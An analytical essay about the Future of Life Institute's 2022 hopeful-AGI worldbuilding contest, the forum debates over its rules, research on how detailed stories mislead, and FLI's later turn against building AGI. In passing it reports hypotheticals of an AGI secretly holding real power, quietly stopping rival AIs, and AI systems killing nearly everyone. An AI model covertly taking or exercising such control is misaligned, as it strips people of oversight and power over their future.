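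Yass left material for a story about a working person's day in his appendix, where he explains how people might operate humanoid robots remotely. Signals from the robot arrive late, so the operator's gloves have to simulate the feel of a hammer, and the simulated hammer vanishes from the hand when the real one turns out to be somewhere else. Yass expected plumbers, builders and fruit-pickers to work like this, and spent over an hour making sure it was feasible. He told readers they could skip the passage because he doubted that such robots would affect the course of history.

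## Whether hopeful stories inform or mislead the public

FLI wanted the stories to make up for a shortage of hopeful stories about the future. In the FLI interview, Yelizarova said that dystopias are everywhere in films and books, and that this affects how people see the future. Aguirre compared society to a parent, who has to imagine a child being run over to prevent it. But a parent who imagined only disasters would be a poor one, because they would never weigh risks against benefits.

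In its announcement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also argued that a vivid warning makes a disaster easy to picture, so people may respond to the fact that it could happen rather than to how likely it is. FLI called this an "all-or-nothing" mentality and feared that it would turn people against a technology altogether. People who hear only that a risk can be reduced still have no reason to accept any of it, so they also need to hear what they might gain. FLI thought too few people had worked that out for AGI.

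It is reasonable to worry that vivid disaster stories make people forget to ask how likely the disaster is, but FLI's own vivid stories of success could have the same effect.

### The podcast

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released *Imagine A World*, a podcast in which Guillaume Riesen interviewed the creators of eight winning entries. FLI asked listeners whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer, and told them it did not endorse any of the ideas. In the notes to the first episode, *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?*, FLI offered scientific advice to storytellers who wanted to write about the technologies involved.

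The only available audience figures are small and come from the hosting site Zencastr, where the episode about Yass's winning world had 78 plays, the Core Central episode had 33 and the Hall of Mirrors episode had 31. Most listeners probably used Spotify, Apple Podcasts or YouTube, where FLI also released the series, so the total audience could be many times larger.

Even a large audience would not show that the stories had changed anyone's mind. To test that, FLI would have had to ask people their views on the future before and after they read a story, and compare their answers with those of people who had read something else.

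### How detail affects belief

Psychologists have studied both parts of the problem, though not with these stories. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off.

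The second group's average was 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first. But an invasion and a break can't be more likely than a break alone, since every future with both includes a break. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing even though adding an event made it less likely.

A complete timeline in a contest entry has at least 46 events. If each has a 90% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all 46 happen is 0.9^46, or about 0.8%. The stories add characters, gadgets and customs, which make the whole world even less likely. FLI had asked for believable worlds rather than probable ones, so entrants did nothing wrong, but readers may confuse the two.

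Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, tested whether stories change beliefs. Some participants read about a psychiatric patient who murders a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were in the story, the more their beliefs about the world agreed with it, and the fewer parts of it struck them as false. When reading instructions made people less absorbed, the story had less effect on their beliefs. Calling the story fact or fiction generally made no difference.

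That last result suggests that even if FLI truthfully told people a story was fiction and not a forecast, an absorbed reader might still adopt its assumptions. Yass saw stories' influence on readers as an advantage. He told FLI's interviewer that worldbuilding is useful because it makes ambitious ideas "feel real and possible".

Whether a hopeful story informs or misleads depends partly on what the reader already believed. It may inform someone who thinks AGI must end in disaster, by making another outcome feel possible, but it may also mislead someone who has never heard of alignment into thinking there is little to worry about.

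### Could the world stay calm for five years?

Readers began to dispute the ground rules in the comments under the announcement. The first commenter expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI. The commenter also expected a singularity at about that time, with technology changing too fast for people to foresee what would follow. On this view, no story that followed the rules could be plausible. A comment near the top of the thread, preserved in the forum's copy of the announcement, warned that such stories would spread wrong assumptions.

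In *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*, Aguirre wrote that FLI was varying one thing at a time and wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". He also pointed out that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, was not guaranteed. Metaculus, a forecasting site he had helped create, gave about a 20% chance that this transition would take more than 60 months.

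That figure only partly supports him, since it also implies an 80% chance that takeoff would be over within five years. Yass distrusted it because, he argued, people who expect a singularity have little motive to bet on a site whose points will be worthless afterwards. Aguirre replied that forecasters on Metaculus do not stake their points, and Yass accepted the correction.

Rohin Shah made a more precise defence. Since entrants could interpret AGI for themselves, he suggested using the term for whatever AI existed about seven years before the singularity. A story set five years later would then take place two years before the singularity. Czynski objected that even a slow takeoff would rule this out (*All of Czynski's Comments + Replies*), and Shah replied with calculations.

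He used a common definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy takes eight years to double before it ever doubles in two. Doubling in eight years means average growth of about 9% a year. Growth is speeding up, so Shah assumed that it reaches 9% about halfway through, and he dated AGI to that moment. Four years of the doubling remain. The two-year doubling follows, and only then comes the first doubling in half a year, which is itself before the singularity. That makes more than six years:

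| Years after AGI | What the economy is doing | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Finishing the eight-year doubling | About 9% |
| 4 to 6 | Doubling in two years | About 41% |
| From 6 | Doubling in six months | About 300% |

Shah's arithmetic shows that the dates can fit. It is less helpful about the calm. If AGI arrives in 2040, the stories take place in year five, when the economy is growing by about 41% a year. A country that fell a year behind would fall a long way behind, and the United States, the EU and China would somehow have to stay in balance throughout. Czynski replied that Shah's scenario would still cause moderate to major disruption in geopolitics, and the table supports him. (Six years is a minimum, though, so an entrant could allow more time between the two doublings.)

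Daniel Kokotajlo, who had run the vignettes workshop the year before, suggested a way to follow the contest's rules without believing in a slow takeoff. In his scenario, the AGI already has every technology, but people have asked it to release them gradually. It also holds all the real power, but delegates decisions to Washington, Brussels and Beijing because people still want those governments to matter. He asked whether FLI would accept this. Jackson Wagner, who did not speak for FLI, thought it was exactly what the contest was looking for, and Aguirre agreed with most of what Wagner had written.

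A day-in-the-life story set in Kokotajlo's world could be seriously misleading even if every detail were true. An official in Brussels might spend the whole day in meetings without mentioning that the AGI could overrule them all. Wagner imagined a worse case in which nobody has solved alignment and AI is on course to destroy humanity by 2050. The contest's timeline ended in 2045, so the stories would show only pleasant new inventions. He expected judges to mark such an entry down as not hopeful enough, but they would have to learn about the danger from another part of it.

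### Playing on "easy mode"

Kokotajlo had a broader worry that would remain even if the rules could be satisfied. Whether the future goes well depends partly on facts nobody can change, such as how hard alignment is and how fast AI improves. An author who has to reach a happy ending will be tempted to set these facts to "easy mode".

He asked readers to imagine a similar contest for optimistic stories about Covid, held in January 2020. Writers would make the virus less infectious and less deadly, and masks and vaccines more effective. A government that planned from those stories might choose lockdowns that were harsh enough to damage the economy but too weak to control the virus.

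Kokotajlo did not object to happy endings, but he wanted authors to start from a realistic situation and then describe what people do to improve it, however difficult that is. People can aim for an unlikely act of cooperation but not for an unusually mild virus. Aguirre "totally" agreed that the interesting successes come from agency rather than luck, and said FLI would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise this. Kokotajlo answered that it was much more important to warn the people who would learn from the entries.

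Wagner later became a finalist with *Peace Through Prophecy*, a joint entry with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley that shared second prize. In its fictional history, a Chinese campaign to automate local administration goes better than expected and sets off a worldwide competition to govern well. Governments adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of proposed policies. In 2038, military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea react to each other's movements until the United States and China each believe the other is invading. The crisis lasts about a day. Governments have become so much wiser by then that they respond by merging the leading AI projects into one international effort to solve alignment.

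Wagner later admitted in the thread that he had made the new institutions sound "effortless and inevitable", when adopting them was a long shot that would take a lot of work. He hoped to inspire that work, and felt that this partly excused the unrealism. The reforms themselves are legitimate by Kokotajlo's test, since people can choose to adopt them. But in the entry's history they begin almost by accident, so a reader can't learn from it how much effort they would take. Wagner also warned against treating any entry, including his own, as evidence that alignment would work itself out.

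Yass disagreed with this kind of history. In a comment under *Appendix to a safe path*, he wrote that it "would not have been honest" to show civic and economic reforms as an especially important part of the future, though he thought most people should keep working on them. Both entries describe a good 2045, but a reader who wanted to help bring one about would get conflicting advice.

Michael Vassar doubted that his own world, Hall of Mirrors, in which the only AGI is kept under quarantine, was plausible. He told the Future of Life Institute interviewer that his best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would arrive much more slowly than in his entry. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even that fast and be handled carefully enough to leave more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. The rules required AGI by 2040, so he could not submit the future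 he found most believable. Kokotajlo had feared something similar, although Vassar made his world safe by assuming remarkable caution rather than an easy alignment problem.

Wagner, one of the finalists, was surprised by how dystopian many of the finalists' stories were, with familiar dangers such as powerful corporations and climate crises. He found few of them gloomy about alignment, which many entrants didn't seem to recognise as a difficult problem. If his impression is right, the stories underplayed the danger that FLI had put first in its questions.

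### Is a familiar future a lie?

Czynski thought better judging would not help, because the rules required every world to look normal. He quoted "Eutopia is Scary", an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a eutopia is a truly good future. Yudkowsky argued that Benjamin Franklin would admit that life has improved since his time, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened by the present. A good future should therefore frighten people today. Czynski considered it dishonest to show them one that doesn't, writing that "A positive vision which is false is a lie."

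Wagner answered that the contest was about 2045, not the final state of civilisation. He said that if people solved alignment, they would probably ask the AGI to change things slowly so they could get used to each improvement. He also argued that if a future is good, there must be an honest way to say why. Otherwise, those who understood it could only keep it secret, make up a nicer one, or describe it so frighteningly that everyone rejected it.

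He himself used Franklin's contemporaries as an example. Someone could horrify the American founders by telling them that people now sit in front of machines all day and eat packaged food from factories. This would be accurate but would mislead them about a world they might on the whole approve of.

Czynski denied that there had to be an honest description that people would like, because a good life for minds very different from ours might not sound appealing in present-day language. He also thought a slow and gentle AGI would be overtaken, since somebody else would soon build one that moved faster. Robert Kralisch replied that a true AGI should be able to stop its rivals without much commotion. That would keep the world looking familiar, but only because the AGI was secretly controlling who could build what.

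"Lie" is too strong for most of the entries. FLI told people that the worlds were not predictions, and several authors discussed their worlds' weak points. But Czynski was right that a familiar setting can mislead. Wagner's example gives authors a way to check for this, by asking whether the founders, or any other outsider, would get a false idea of the whole from the chosen details. In David Wood's story, Patricia's disgust at the copy of her husband is useful because it includes something that a reader in 2022 would find disturbing in a pleasant day.

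### Stories without a required ending

Kokotajlo had already tried another method in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He aimed for the most realistic course of events he could manage. He planned to continue until the story reached utopia, extinction or something else, so the ending would depend on the years before it.

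*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's team, has two endings. The team first followed events to a catastrophe in which AI systems kill nearly everyone. It then went back to roughly the same starting point and wrote a more hopeful branch, in which people slow down and keep control, though a small group ends up with enormous power. Readers can see which decision separates the two branches, whereas a contest entry contains only the successful branch.

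Writing forwards makes it harder to adjust the facts to suit an ending, but it doesn't protect readers from the conjunction fallacy, because a long and detailed catastrophe is also much less likely than it feels. Kokotajlo's group has partly dealt with this by publishing separate forecasts and revising them. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again shortened the group's timelines slightly.

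Automated coding is not AGI, so these dates can't be compared directly with the contest's. But FLI set 2040 as the latest year for AGI, and that now looks late beside forecasts like these. An earlier date makes the rules harder to satisfy. If AGI arrived in 2030, the great powers would have to stay in balance for 15 years before the stories began, and the six years in Shah's calculation would end in 2036.

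### FLI's later contests

FLI's next creative contests were about danger. In *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined*, FLI asked for work that would explain superintelligence and the risks of developing it. The 2025 contest based on Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* also aimed to raise awareness of the threat to human survival, although it allowed for some hopeful entries. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* page lists a dozen ideas, including a video game, a political party's platform, and a 3,000-word story about a person in 2050 who reflects on how humanity came to flourish.

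This brief is better in one respect, because a character who looks back has to explain how things went well, whereas Asimov and Patricia could leave that to the timeline. The story can also be at least three times as long. FLI had also thought more about reach. Judges considered each entrant's plan for finding an audience, and FLI might add a $500 grant to carry it out. A positive vision that explained how people had got there might also win one of the $2,500 special prizes.

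A later course used worldbuilding to introduce newcomers, especially people outside technical fields, to questions about AI's long-term future. Aguirre was one of the guest lecturers.

What counted as a good future changed most. In 2022, every world had to include AGI, and Aguirre defended the rules by arguing that AGI need not bring a singularity or a catastrophe within five years. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argued that developing AGI on the present course would undermine civilisation, that people would lose control of it, and that it might well lead to a world war. He called for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence, and for building AI tools that people can control instead.

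His 2025 paper *Control Inversion* argued that increasingly capable AI would absorb power rather than grant it, according to the newsletter Import AI. If so, an equilibrium between the United States, the EU and China could survive only in name, much as in Kokotajlo's version of the rules.

Aguirre's positions do not strictly contradict each other, since an outcome can be possible and still unlikely on the present course. But anyone who reads the 2022 stories as FLI's picture of where to go next will be out of date, because Aguirre, its executive director, now wants people to stop before they build artificial general intelligence, which every story had to include.
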